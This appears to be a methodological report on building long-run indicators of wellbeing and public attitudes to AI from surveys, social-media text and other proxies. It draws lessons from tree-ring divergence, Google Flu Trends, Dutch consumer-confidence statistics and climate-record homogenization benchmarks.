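A proxy can also pass its tests and fail later. In *On the 'Divergence Problem' in Northern Forests*, D'Arrigo, Wilson and colleagues review evidence that trees at many far northern sites have become less sensitive to temperature since about the middle of the twentieth century, so estimates based on their rings show less warming than thermometers there do. If the same happened in earlier warm periods, the estimates would understate that warmth too, and the present would look more exceptional than it is.

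The main reply is that the problem seems limited in place and time. According to Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, a 2004 study by Cook and colleagues compared northern trees with trees further south. The two groups agreed reasonably well from medieval times until the 1960s, after which only the northern group diverged from thermometer readings. This suggests a recent cause, possibly a human one, such as air pollution that reduces sunlight. Others have argued that part of the divergence is an artefact of sampling large living trees. The agreement between the groups is reassuring, but they could also have agreed if the same error affected both in an earlier warm period.

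Online text could diverge from wellbeing for the reasons described earlier, including changes in who posts and in how much AI writes. An analyst who calibrated an index on the years before 2022 would avoid AI-written text in the calibration but then apply the index to years with a lot of it. The verification period should therefore include recent years, even if they make the index look worse. Wellbeing researchers have an advantage over climatologists because they can keep running surveys alongside the index, so a divergence will appear as a growing gap between the two.

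### What went wrong with Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends suffered from both accidental matches and divergence. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like symptoms, using searches it had calibrated against reports from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) describes how Google looked among 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points on flu. With so many candidates, some terms match by accident. Google had to remove terms about high-school basketball, which matched the flu reports only because the basketball season is also in winter. The remaining terms may still have reflected winter as well as flu, and the service missed the early wave of swine flu in 2009, which came outside the normal flu season.

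Google then revised the model, but from August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. In early 2013 they were more than double the CDC's figures. Lazer and colleagues suspect that Google's changes to its search engine, such as suggesting related searches, contributed to the errors. They also found that the CDC's figures from three weeks earlier were a better guide to current flu than the search-based estimates.

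That comparison would be a good test for a wellbeing index too. National ladder scores change slowly, so last year's survey is a strong competitor, and an index that cannot beat it adds nothing to the average estimate for this year. (It might still detect a sudden change sooner.)

### How well tweets match surveys

The Human Flourishing Geographic Index, one of the largest attempts to measure wellbeing from text, uses language models to classify about 10 billion geolocated tweets by what they express, such as happiness, anxiety or belief in God. It gives annual scores for up to 61 countries from 2011 to 2023. In the comparison with the World Values Survey described at the start of this report, Iacus and colleagues estimated one factor from the tweet measures and another from the survey questions. A factor is what several measures have in common, and a measure's loading is its correlation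 with that factor.

The tweet measures of happiness, life satisfaction, inner peace, depression and anxiety had absolute loadings of 0.92 or more. The survey questions on happiness, life satisfaction and control over one's life had loadings from 0.68 to 0.96. The correlation between the two factors was 0.25, but it depended noticeably on individual countries. Without Greece, it would have been 0.41.

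The agreement was better for other subjects.

| Subject | Survey | Correlation of the two factors | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental wellbeing | World Values Survey | 0.25 | −0.08 to 0.58 |
| Physical health problems | European Social Survey | 0.50 | 0.09 to 0.91 |
| Religion | World Values Survey | 0.58 | 0.39 to 0.77 |

Iacus and colleagues suggest that tweets match the survey more closely when the two measure more similar things. Both covered belief in God and an afterlife, for instance, while the survey had no equivalent of the tweet measures of depression and anxiety. The researchers acknowledge that three subjects are too few to confirm this. The match may also be closer for religion because countries differ greatly in how religious they are, which makes a correlation easier to detect.

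If the correlation of 0.25 also applied to changes over time, direct calibration would recover only about 6% of a real change. Inverse calibration would recover all of it on average, but the noise in a single year would be nearly four times the normal variation in wellbeing. The actual correlation over time is unknown because the comparison has too few repeat observations. It has 42 observations from 30 countries, so at most 12 are repeats.

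Better methods of scoring text can produce scores that correlate much more strongly with survey answers across places. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared over a billion tweets with 1.73 million answers to a Gallup survey across 1,208 American counties. Counties that scored as more positive on two popular word lists had lower life satisfaction, with correlations of −0.21 and −0.27. Scores from models trained on the Gallup answers had correlations of 0.51 to 0.64 with those answers.

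A few common words caused much of the error. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of the positive words that one list counted, and people used them more in poorer and less happy counties. Removing these three words changed the list's correlation with happiness from −0.13 to +0.13. Among 2,321 individual Facebook users, however, the same list had a very weak positive correlation with wellbeing before any correction. The relationship between words and wellbeing can therefore have opposite signs across people and across places, and it could differ again across years.

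The trained models may also rely on signs of wealth and education. An index of income and education had a correlation of 0.59 with life satisfaction in these counties, about as high as the best models' predictions, and controlling for income and education removed much of the link between language and wellbeing. A model that relies on the vocabulary of prosperous places can rank counties well, but it might record no change if people in a prosperous county became lonelier while keeping their jobs and vocabulary.

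Jaidka and colleagues tested their approach over time and found that models built on tweets from 2012–2013 predicted wellbeing in 2015–2016 almost as well as before. The models could therefore still rank 373 counties three years later. But if the ranking had hardly changed, a list of the counties' incomes from 2012 would probably have passed the same test. To test whether the index tracks change, one would compare each county's rise or fall in the index with its rise or fall in the survey.

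In *Towards Well-Being Measurement with Social Media Across Space, Time and Cultures*, Kjell, Giorgi and colleagues (2023) are optimistic that newer methods can pass such tests, especially methods that follow the same users over time. Several of these researchers helped develop the methods. Even so, the paper describes early Twitter time series as unreliable and says that methods for tracking change are only now maturing. On this evidence, an index of posts can supplement wellbeing surveys but cannot replace them.

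### Correcting a classifier with a few human labels

Calibration can also correct an earlier step, in which software labels each post. Human labels are accurate but expensive, while a language model can label millions of posts cheaply with some errors. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. For an average, *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the formula as

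estimate = (average machine label, all posts) + (average of human label − machine label, checked posts)

The second part measures the machine's average error on a small random sample and removes it from the result for the full collection.

Suppose that a classifier labels 30% of a million posts as sad. People then check a random 1,000 of them.

| Invented sample of 1,000 posts | Person says sad | Person says not sad | Total |
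|---|---|---|---|
| Machine says sad | 190 | 100 | 290 |
| Machine says not sad | 30 | 680 | 710 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

In this sample, the machine's figure is 29% and the human figure is 22%, so the machine overestimates by 7 percentage points. Subtracting that from the machine's 30% for the million posts gives a corrected estimate of 23%. Its standard error is 1.1 points, compared with 1.3 for the 1,000 human labels alone. Without the machine, people would have to label about 1,370 posts to reach the same precision.

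The formula can be refined to give the machine labels less weight when they are less accurate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) multiplies both machine averages by a number λ, which can be chosen to minimize the standard error. Setting λ to 0 removes the machine labels, and setting it to 1 gives the formula above. In the example, the best value is about 0.61, which gives an estimate of 22.6% with a standard error of 1.0 points. This is as precise as an estimate from about 1,800 human labels alone. As with the calibration of a proxy, the gain depends on r², here the squared correlation between the machine's labels and the human ones. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) confirms that the machine labels save no human work if the two are unrelated.

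Analysts can also make the correction when they use the labels in a further analysis, such as a regression of sadness on chatbot use. Errors in the labels could bias that regression, particularly if the classifier makes different mistakes on posts by heavy chatbot users. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes several ways to correct for this bias. It also finds that analysts can get more precise results by keeping a language model's probability for each possible label, instead of only the most likely label.

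The method's main advantage for a long-run indicator is that it works even if the classifier's accuracy changes. If people check a new random sample of posts every year, the correction accounts for changes in slang, in users and in the classifier itself. The sample must be new because the formula assumes that the checked posts come from the same population as the rest. The analyst must also keep the checked posts out of the classifier's training data, or its errors will look smaller than they are.

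The human labels could be people's own survey answers. An analyst could predict ladder scores from the posts of a million users, ask a random 1,000 of them for their actual scores, and correct the average prediction by the average difference. If enough of them answered, the corrected average would measure the users' wellbeing and not just the mood of their posts, though it would still leave out everyone who never posts.

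## Combining the records into one estimate with its uncertainty

Even after correction and calibration, several records that measure the same quantity in the same units may disagree. An analyst combines them by estimating θ(t) in the measurement equation from all of them at once. Before choosing a method, the designers of an indicator should decide whether its records belong in a single index.

### One index or several series

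A single index is easy to follow and usually has less noise than any of its parts, but it hides disagreement between them. Suppose a survey puts concern about AI at 52%, with a standard error of 1.5 points, and a calibrated text measure puts it at 40%, with a standard error of 4. The usual average, weighted by inverse variance, is 50.5%, which doesn't show the 12-point gap between the two records. That gap has a standard error of √(1.5² + 4²), or 4.3 points, so chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 200 times. The analyst should look for the cause of the gap before averaging.

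Publishing the series separately keeps such gaps visible, but readers must then weigh the series themselves, and few know enough about the methods to do so. Advocates can also quote whichever result suits their argument, such as Pew's small rise in negative views of AI or Quinnipiac's large one.

An index works best when its records are repeated measurements of one thing, such as several surveys that include the ladder question. The differences between the records should then be constant apart from noise. If the differences drift or change direction, as they do between Pew's figure for concern and Gallup's figure for harm, separate series are more informative.

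Statistics Netherlands reports overall consumer confidence alongside one index for the economic climate, another for willingness to buy, and the results for all five questions, as van den Brakel, Krieg and Smeets (2024) explain in *Structural Time Series Models for Consumer Confidence indicators*. The extra detail is useful because, as Rabobank's *A good time to buy* found, the question about major purchases consistently explained households' spending in the near future better than the headline index did.

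### Linking questions by their ratios

Pollsters change their questions as the news changes, so political scientists have combined incomplete survey series for decades. *The Dyad Ratios Algorithm for Estimating Latent Public Opinion* (Stimson, 2017) describes one method for doing this, which dates from 1988. Stimson uses it to measure "policy mood", the American public's general leaning towards liberal or conservative policies. His data cover 154 questions over 65 years, but about 67% of the question-year combinations are empty. These gaps rule out principal components analysis, the standard way to find what many variables have in common, because it needs a complete table.

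Stimson's algorithm compares answers to each question only with answers to the same question in other years. If 46% of people gave the liberal answer one year and 50% the next, the ratio of the earlier year to the later one is 0.92. The algorithm sets the last year of the series to 100 and averages the ratios for all the questions that pollsters asked in both that year and the year before. If the average is 0.92, the earlier year gets a value of 92. The algorithm repeats this back to the start of the series. Because working backwards gives later years more influence, the algorithm also works forwards from the first year and averages the two results.

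It then correlates each question with the combined series and uses the squared correlation as the question's weight. It recalculates the series with these weights and repeats until no weight changes by more than 0.001. Finally, it converts the result back to percentages, so a score of 60 means the typical question drew 60% liberal answers. On six questions without gaps, the resulting series correlated at 0.986 with the series from principal components analysis.

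Ratios remove a question's offset only if the offset multiplies the true value. If the offset adds to the true value, as in the measurement equation, questions with small percentages have too much influence. For example, the share of Americans more excited than concerned about AI fell from 18% to 9% between 2021 and 2026, a ratio of 0.5. The share more concerned than excited rose by more points, from 37% to 52%, but its ratio is only 1.4.

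The weights are also unreliable when a question has few readings. Stimson's *Documentation for the Dyad Ratios Algorithm* includes an example with 35 series on distrust of British politics, eight of which had only two readings. Any two points lie on a straight line, so each of those eight had a correlation of 1 or −1 with the result and received the maximum weight. A series with 16 readings received a weight of 0.06. Most series on attitudes to AI are still short, so equal weights, or weights based on known standard errors, would probably be safer.

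Even with long series, the weights measure how closely each series agrees with the combined estimate, not how accurate it is. When Stimson combined polls on President Trump's approval in 2017, Gallup supplied 211 readings and ten other pollsters supplied 51 in total. Gallup's correlation with the result was 1.000, largely because most of the data came from Gallup.

### Modelling how people answer

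Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it relates the chance of a correct answer to a pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. In opinion research, a person's attitude takes the place of ability. Polls have rarely asked enough questions on one subject to estimate each respondent's attitude, so Caughey and Warshaw (2015), in *Dynamic Estimation of Latent Opinion Using a Hierarchical Group-Level IRT Model*, estimate averages for groups, such as the residents of one state. The probability that a member of group g gives the positive answer to question k is

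p = Φ( [θ(g,t) − κ(k)] / √(σ(k)² + σ(θ)²) )

Here θ(g,t) is the group's average attitude, κ(k) is the question's difficulty, σ(k) is the noise in answers to it, and σ(θ) is the spread of attitudes within the group. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. The difficulty acts as the offset, and a noisier question has a lower sensitivity.

Suppose both σs are 1 and the average attitude rises from 0 to 0.5. Positive answers rise from 50% to 64% on a question with a difficulty of 0, and from 8% to 14% on one with a difficulty of 2. In the model, both increases reflect the same change of opinion, but Stimson's ratios would be 1.3 for the first question and 1.8 for the second.

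This advantage depends on both questions measuring the same attitude. Stimson objects that two questions can have different percentages because they measure different things, not because one is harder to agree with. A model given Pew's 9% and Quinnipiac's 34% would treat feeling more excited than concerned as a harder version of expecting more good than harm. The analyst therefore has to choose the questions carefully. They must also all point the same way. *Ideal Point MRP* explains that otherwise the model does not determine which end of the scale is which.

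The basic model keeps each question's difficulty and noise constant over time. Caughey and Warshaw's supplementary materials (2014) list time-varying question parameters as an extension, but these parameters cannot all vary freely. If every question could become easier at once, the model could not distinguish this from a change of opinion.

Caughey and Warshaw's estimates of policy mood have a correlation of 0.78 with Stimson's, even though they left out an important part of his data, the questions about whether the government should do more or less than it does now. The broad movements seem fairly robust to the choice of model and questions, but the details are not. McGann's *Estimating the Political Center* (2014) presents another item response model, which estimates the spread of opinion as well as its centre. That would be useful for attitudes to AI, where a steady average could hide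 growing division.

### Offsets for countries and interviews

Christopher Claassen adapted this approach to comparisons between countries. *Estimating Smooth Country–Year Panels of Public Opinion* (2018) develops six versions of his model and tests them on surveys about support for democracy. Stan's *Estimating dynamic latent opinion*, a guide to fitting the model, starts from the number of people in country i and year t who gave the positive answer to question k. In its fullest form, the model sets the expected share of positive answers, η, as

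log[η / (1 − η)] = λ(k) + δ(i,k) + γ(k)·θ(i,t)

where λ(k) is the question's general offset, γ(k) is its sensitivity, and δ(i,k) is an extra offset for that question in that country. The extra offset could absorb a local habit such as Egyptians' unusually high answers on life satisfaction, provided the habit stays the same over time.

The model also allows answers to vary by more than sampling error, which changes how much weight each survey gets. At 50%, the standard error is 1.6 points for a survey of 1,000 people and 0.5 points for a survey of 10,000, so a model with only sampling error would give the larger survey ten times the weight. If each survey also has a 3-point error from its wording or its sample, the larger one should get only about 1.2 times the weight. *Modeling Dynamic Comparative Public Opinion* reports a better fit with a different model of this type, although a good fit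 does not prove that the offsets are right.

Multivariate state-space models, which follow several series together, can let offsets drift. van den Brakel and Krieg (2015), in *Dealing with small sample sizes, rotation group bias and discontinuities*, apply one to the Dutch Labour Force Survey, which interviews each household five times at three-month intervals. The first interview consistently gives higher unemployment than the other four. Their model is

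Y(j,t) = θ(t) + λ(j,t) + β(j)·x(j,t) + e(j,t)

Here Y(j,t) is the estimate from households at their jth interview, λ(j,t) is that interview's offset, β(j)·x(j,t) is the break from a redesign, and e(j,t) is survey error. Every series has a sensitivity of 1 because all five estimate the same number. The data cannot show which interview is correct, so the model uses the first interview as the standard and sets its offset to zero.

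### How fast opinion may move

Every model that borrows information from neighbouring years needs an assumption about how quickly opinion changes. Claassen's model uses a random walk, in which each year's value is the previous one plus a random step. The model estimates the typical size of a step from the data and updates its estimate in proportion to the surprise in each new reading:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (new reading − old estimate)

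K = P / (P + s²)

P is the variance of the forecast's error and s is the standard error of the reading. Suppose opinion usually moves by 2 points a year and then jumps by 14, as concern about AI did in 2023. With an annual survey that has a standard error of 0.9, K settles at about 0.85 and the estimate rises by 12 points in the first year. With only a text measure that has a standard error of 4, K is about 0.39 and the estimate rises by 5.5 points. The published series would at first show much less than the real change, though later readings would close the gap.

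The Dutch state-space models use the smoother trend described earlier, which cannot jump. Stimson's algorithm smooths its estimates by mixing each value with earlier and later ones, using the amount of smoothing that minimizes forecast errors. He justifies this by arguing that opinion moves more smoothly than survey results, but says readers need not agree. Kołczyńska and Bürkner (2023) compare four kinds of trend, including random walks and flexible curves.

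The assumed shape of the trend can change the conclusion. A straight line fitted to Jones's daily survey shows support for AI development falling by about a third of a point a year on his seven-point scale. His model with one turning point shows support rising, then falling nearly three times as steeply as the straight line. Analysts should therefore publish results under more than one assumption, especially around events that may have changed opinion suddenly.

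### When one question replaces another

Stimson's software treats a reworded question as a new series and never calculates a ratio between the old and new wordings. The two series can be linked only if both versions were asked in the same period or other questions span the change. Suppose an old question gets 40% in year 1 and 50% in year 3, while its replacement gets 60% in year 3 and 54% in year 5. Setting both year 3 figures to 100 gives 80 for year 1 and 90 for year 5, a rise of 12.5%. But if chance made the old question's year 3 figure two points too high, year 1 should be 83 and the rise only 8%. An error in the overlap year affects every comparison across it, so that year should have a larger sample than an ordinary year.

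Item response and state-space models can join two questions that never overlapped, but only by assuming that opinion changed little in between. If opinion follows a random walk with typical steps of 2 points a year, a four-year gap adds an error of 2 × √4, or 4 points, to any comparison across it. The estimates will still form a continuous line, so the published series should mark the years without data.

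### Social media and Dutch consumer confidence

Statistics Netherlands tested whether social media could improve or replace its monthly survey of consumer confidence. *Social media as a data source for official statistics* (van den Brakel, Söhler and colleagues, 2016) combined the survey with an index of mood in Dutch posts. The index averaged the balance of positive and negative messages on public Facebook pages and in tweets containing personal pronouns. Its designers had tried several combinations of posts and chose the one that correlated best with the survey.

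Between June 2010 and March 2015, the survey's balance was always negative and the social-media index was always positive, so their levels were not comparable, though their movements might have been. The researchers gave each series its own smooth trend and estimated a correlation of 0.92 between changes in the two slopes. A test clearly rejected a correlation of zero (p = 0.005). The data also clearly rejected a correlation of 1, which would have meant that a single trend drove both series and would have been an argument for replacing the survey.

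Adding social media data improved precision modestly. The final version of *Social media as a data source for official statistics* (2017) reports that it reduced the standard error by about 17% for estimates of the current month made before the survey results arrived. Once the results had arrived, social media added little, and using the survey's own data back to 2000 helped at least as much. The time-series model by itself was more useful for measuring change. Its standard errors for month-to-month changes were 47% smaller than the survey's when it could use later data, and 17% smaller when it could not.

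Because the designers had selected posts for their correlation with the survey, the researchers were concerned that the index might not measure the same thing as the survey and that the relationship between the two might not last. They concluded in the 2016 draft that the two measured different phenomena, but left the question open in the final version. There they suggest building an index closer to the survey's questions, for example from searches for cars and household appliances and from actual purchases. In the draft, they also warn that the model's standard errors are too small because they treat its estimated variances as known.

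A correlation of 0.92 is encouraging, but it comes from less than five years of data, covering roughly one slump and recovery. For an indicator of AI's effects, the study supports using posts as an early signal between surveys, with regular checks that the correlation still holds.

### Errors that records share

Suppose that the survey and text measure at the start of this section have independent errors. Weighting each by 1 over its squared standard error, as with the Dutch parallel run, gives weights of 1/1.5² = 0.444 and 1/4² = 0.0625. The survey therefore gets 88% of the total weight and the text measure 12%. The standard error of the average is

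1 / √(0.444 + 0.0625) = 1.4 points

The text measure thus improves the survey's precision only from 1.5 to 1.4. Now suppose that both records also share an error with a standard deviation of 2 points, perhaps because people who dislike technology avoid both surveys and social media. The shared error pushes both figures the same way, so no choice of weights can remove it. The true standard error is

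√(1.4² + 2²) = 2.4 points

Adding more records does not solve the problem either. The table shows averages of invented surveys, each with an independent error of 1.5 points and a shared error of 2 points.

| Number of surveys | Standard error ignoring shared error | True standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 0.38 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 2.0 |

Records can share an error because they are weighted to the same population figures, because every pollster moves to the web, or because AI-written text appears on every platform. Calibration also creates shared error, since a text measure fitted to a survey inherits any constant error in that survey. The final Dutch paper adds that a survey and social media may match closely partly because similar groups are missing from both. Weights based on agreement, such as Stimson's, increase the problem by giving more weight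 to records that share an error.

Analysts cannot determine the size of a shared error from the records alone. The Dutch consumer confidence model allows short-term fluctuations in its five questions to move together, because good or bad economic news affects all the answers. An error common to all the questions would look the same as this real change in opinion. To tell them apart, analysts need outside evidence, such as a parallel run or a small survey with an unusually high response rate.

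In the example with the survey and text measure, a constant shared error would cancel out of a comparison between two years, leaving a standard error of √2 × 1.4, or 2.0 points. If the shared error were unrelated from one year to the next, the standard error would be √2 × 2.4, or 3.5 points. How accurately a long-run indicator measures change therefore depends mainly on how much its shared errors vary over time.

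### Publishing many versions of the series

Corrections also introduce errors shared across many years. Suppose a survey finds concern at 46% in 2028 and 47% in 2029, then changes its method and finds 51% in 2030 and 52% in 2031. A parallel run shows that the new method adds 3 points, with a standard error of 1. The analyst adds 3 points to both old figures, but the right correction could easily be 2 or 4, which would put the same 1-point error in both.

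| Correction to old figures | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | Rise, 2028–2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 48 | 49 | 51 | 52 | 4 |
| +3 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 52 | 3 |
| +4 | 50 | 51 | 51 | 52 | 2 |

The rise across the break is uncertain, but the rise from 2028 to 2029 is 1 point in every version. Separate error margins for each year would hide this. A reader who saw 49 and 50, each with a standard error of 1, would wrongly calculate a standard error of 1.4 for the rise.

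Climate scientists avoid this problem by publishing an ensemble, a large set of plausible versions of the same series. The land temperature record by Chan and colleagues, described at the start of this report, is one example. To build an ensemble for an AI indicator, a program would draw a plausible size for every correction, a date for every uncertain break, a sensitivity for every proxy and error rates for every classifier. Some versions would add 0.3 to Gallup's 2008 ladder scores, for example, and others would add 0.6. The program would apply the drawn values to the records, add random sampling error, run the combining model and save the result, then repeat the process perhaps 1,000 times. Within each version, a correction has to keep the same value throughout, and an error shared by several records has to be applied to all of them together.

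Users can then calculate a quantity, such as the change over ten years, in every version and see how much the answers vary. Dave Armstrong added a simple form of this to Stimson's software. His addition redraws the number of people giving each answer and recalculates the series. In the British example, distrust was 44.4 in 1985 (range 42.6 to 45.6) and 43.2 in 1987 (range 41.5 to 44.3). The ranges overlap, but distrust fell between those years in all 50 versions. These versions include only sampling error, so they probably make the fall look more certain than it is.

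Uncertainty about corrections also accumulates. If a survey changes its method five times in forty years, and each correction has an independent standard error of 1.1 points, a comparison of the first years with the last has a standard error of √5 × 1.1, or about 2.5 points, before any sampling error. An ensemble includes this accumulated uncertainty automatically. It cannot include errors that nobody thought of, so some versions should also use different models, weights and assumptions about how fast opinion moves.

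## Testing the procedure on artificial data and publishing revisions

An ensemble of plausible versions shows how much a result depends on the corrections, but every version could be wrong in the same direction. Climatologists check for this with artificial data, as they do when they test proxies. In blind benchmarking, they simulate temperatures at a network of stations, add breaks and drift like those in real data, and give the altered series to analysts, who correct them without seeing the originals. Comparing the corrected series with the originals shows how much error remains.

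### The European exercise

*Benchmarking homogenization algorithms for monthly data* (Venema, Mestre and colleagues, 2012) describes HOME, a European exercise. Venema generated networks of 5, 9 or 15 stations with 100 years of monthly temperatures, which varied and correlated like those of real European networks. He added about five breaks per station, with sizes drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8 °C. In 30% of the networks, he also made 30% of the stations break at the same time. He gave each network its own climate trend, so participants could not use their knowledge of global warming to guess the answer. Only Venema knew the true data until the deadline had passed.

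Participants submitted 25 sets of corrected data. The table shows some of the temperature results, with the typical trend error in °C per century.

| Method | Breaks found | Trend error, single stations | Trend error, network averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | | 1.19 | 0.53 |
| PRODIGE (pairs of stations, judged by an expert) | 39% | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Pairwise algorithm, small-network version | 40% | 0.61 | 0.46 |
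| ACMANT (automatic, with a reference series) | 50% | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Testing each station on its own | 21% | 2.52 | 1.15 |

PRODIGE removed almost three quarters of the trend error at single stations. The pairwise algorithm found about as many breaks but left nearly twice the error, so the number of breaks found is a poor guide to the accuracy of the trend. ACMANT improved single stations but made the network averages worse than no correction, which would be a serious fault in a national indicator because it is itself an average.

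Testing each station without comparing it to its neighbours roughly doubled the error. Only one participant tried this, and strongly curved trends in some of the simulated climates may have made the test less accurate. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about indicators of AI's effects, because there are few good comparable series to check them against.

The results also depended on who ran the software. When one first-time user ran a leading program, the errors in the monthly network averages were 75% larger than in the raw data. The program's developers, who corrected more networks, reduced the errors by 6%.

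After the deadline, ACMANT's developer submitted an improved version with a network trend error of 0.19. It would have been among the best entries, but he had tuned it on the benchmark, and Venema and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to real data. The benchmark was also unrealistic in that corrections to neighbouring stations did not tend to go in the same direction, whereas in real networks they did. The artificial network averages therefore started with smaller errors than real ones, which made them harder to improve.

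### Eight artificial Americas

*Benchmarking the performance of pairwise homogenization of surface temperatures* (Williams, Menne and Thorne, 2012) tested the pairwise algorithm on eight artificial versions of the American network, built from climate simulations. Thorne added the errors and kept them secret from Williams and Menne, the algorithm's developers, until they had finished their runs. Williams and Menne ran the algorithm with its standard settings and with 100 random combinations of other reasonable settings.

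In one artificial world with no errors, no version of the algorithm noticeably changed the national trend. Four other worlds had different climates but the same set of breaks, many of which created false warming. In all four, every version moved the national trend towards the truth, and in one of them the standard settings removed more than 95% of the error. Performance depended more on the kind of breaks than on the climate.

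The hardest world had about ten mostly small breaks per station, and 60% of them came from groups biased in one direction. Every version of the algorithm moved the trend in the right direction, but not far enough. The algorithm missed many small breaks, and because these also affected neighbouring stations, they probably distorted its estimates of the breaks it did find.

When a procedure's errors tend to go in one direction, the uncertainty around its estimate is lopsided. For real American maximum temperatures from 1979 to 2010, the raw trend was 0.11 °C per decade, while versions of the algorithm gave 0.15 to 0.30, with a median of 0.24. If these versions undercorrected as they did in the simulations, the true trend is more likely to be above that median than below it. A wellbeing indicator could have the same problem if pollsters made many small changes that each lowered the answers slightly.

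The Spanish MULTITEST project later compared freely available homogenization programs automatically, using 100 random samples for each test. Guijarro, López and colleagues report in *Homogenization of monthly series of temperature and precipitation* that, in one of the more realistic tests, random breaks gave ten-station networks a typical error of 0.82 °C. ACMANT reduced this error to 0.28 °C and the pairwise algorithm reduced it to 0.45 °C, while testing stations individually raised it to 1.11 °C.

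The ranking changed when many stations shifted in the same direction within a decade. Most programs still worked well when four stations in ten shifted this way, but pairwise methods did best when seven or more did. In another test, 36 of 40 stations shifted upwards around 1975, and every program that could process the data treated most of the shift as real warming. Guijarro and colleagues advise adding unaffected series from outside the network, such as those of a neighbouring country.

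### A benchmark for AI indicators

A similar benchmark for AI indicators could simulate a country's life evaluation from 2010 to 2040, including ordinary fluctuations and a recession or two. Its designers would use the measurement equation to generate six surveys, four text indices and two service records from each true path. They would need three kinds of path:

- AI has no effect.
- AI gradually lowers life evaluation by 0.2 rungs of the ladder between 2023 and 2040.
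- AI lowers it by 0.2 rungs at once in late 2022.

The sudden fall is probably the hardest to recover, because it comes just before platforms closed their data and while pollsters were changing their methods.

| Artificial change | How to simulate it |
|---|---|
| Survey mode | Most surveys move to the web within three years, and most shift in the same direction |
| New wording | Surveys change at different times, and the metadata omit some of the changes |
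| Platform closure | A text index ends in 2023, and its replacement overlaps with it for six months or not at all |
| AI-written text | AI's share of posts grows from zero to 40%, changing the tone on every platform and lowering each index's sensitivity |

Parallel runs and split samples give some idea of how large realistic breaks are. Gallup's political questions lowered ladder scores by 0.3 to 0.6, and the Dutch redesign changed the share of positive answers by 5 to 17 percentage points. These cases are too few to show what is typical, so the designers should try several sets of breaks. One set should have no breaks, to test whether the procedure damages good data, and another should have many small breaks in the same direction. The metadata should also list some changes that had no effect, as the metadata for several of the artificial Americas did.

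Three paths and four sets of breaks make twelve combinations, and 100 random draws of each make 1,200 datasets. An automatic procedure could correct them all, while teams that work by hand could correct a random sample of 24. The people who create the data should not also build the indicator.

The main score should be the error in the estimated change since 2022, reported separately for each path. The invented results below show why.

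| Estimated change, in rungs | No effect (truth 0) | Slow fall (truth −0.20) | Sudden fall (truth −0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Procedure A | +0.03 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Procedure B | 0.00 | −0.18 | −0.04 |

Procedure B is more accurate on two of the three paths, but on the third it wrongly removes four fifths of the sudden fall as an artificial break. An analyst who tested only the other two paths would choose Procedure B.

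The designers should also report how often a procedure finds an effect when there is none, how often its 90% range contains the true value, and how many datasets it makes worse. The share of breaks found is useful for improving the software but should not decide the ranking.

### The dispute over adjusted temperatures

Good results on artificial data have not ended arguments about the corrections made to real data. Hausfather, Cowtan and colleagues report in *Evaluating the impact of U.S. Historical Climatology Network homogenization* that the corrections roughly double the past century's warming trend in the United States. This made the corrections politically controversial, although their effect on the worldwide land trend is proportionally much smaller.

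One criticism is that the adjustments are unstable. The American agency NOAA reruns the pairwise algorithm on its global dataset almost every day. O'Neill and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the Homogenization Adjustments Applied to European Temperature Records*, analysed 3,689 versions that O'Neill had downloaded over ten years. In the current edition of the dataset, they compared the breaks at 847 European stations with the stations' documented histories. Of all the breaks the algorithm had ever identified at these stations, 64% appeared in a quarter of the runs or fewer, and only 16% in more than three quarters. Only 19% were within a year of a documented change, and 67% had no documented change within three years.

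The stability figures make a single run look worse than it is, because a break that appeared in only one run counts as much as one that appeared in every run. The study groups breaks by how often they appeared. Based on each group's midpoint, about half the breaks in a typical run appear in more than three quarters of runs, and fewer than a fifth appear in a quarter of runs or fewer.

At Cheb in the Czech Republic, for example, the algorithm chose 18 dates over 1,770 runs. Two appeared in every run, and one matched a documented change of instrument in 1955. Three others, in late 2012 and 2013, were probably the same break with slightly different dates. But the overall correction to Cheb's trend was between −0.8 and −0.5 °C per century in only 59% of runs, so someone studying only that station could get a different trend by downloading the data on another day.

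The poor match with documented changes is harder to interpret. Station histories are incomplete, and NOAA runs the algorithm without them outside the United States. However, at Valentia Observatory in Ireland, parallel measurements showed that a move in 2001 lowered the readings by 0.3 °C, and none of the five versions of the algorithm that an earlier study checked detected this change.

O'Neill and colleagues did not examine how the corrections affect long-term trends. Their results are good evidence that corrections to individual stations can be unreliable, but not that the average warming is wrong, since random errors at many stations largely cancel out. They also raise a more serious objection for averages, that growing towns may have warmed many of the neighbouring stations. Correcting a rural station to match them could then add false warming to its record.

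### A network built to stay the same

Partly in response to criticism of its older stations, NOAA began building the Climate Reference Network in 2001. It has 114 stations across the contiguous United States, in rural places away from direct urban influence. Each has three calibrated thermometers, so a faulty one should stand out from the other two. The network's records need no correction, so they are a good test of corrected records from other stations.

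Hausfather and colleagues compared the two networks from 2004 to 2015. They first reran the pairwise algorithm without the reference stations, so that its corrections would not depend on them. They then examined 651 pairs of old and reference stations within 100 miles of each other. The corrections brought the old stations' trends much closer to those of their reference neighbours.

This is strong evidence that the corrections improve the records of individual stations, even though two of the researchers had developed the algorithm. But it does not directly test the large corrections for earlier decades. The national averages of the raw and corrected data hardly differed after 2004, because the changes that had most distorted the trend were largely over by then.

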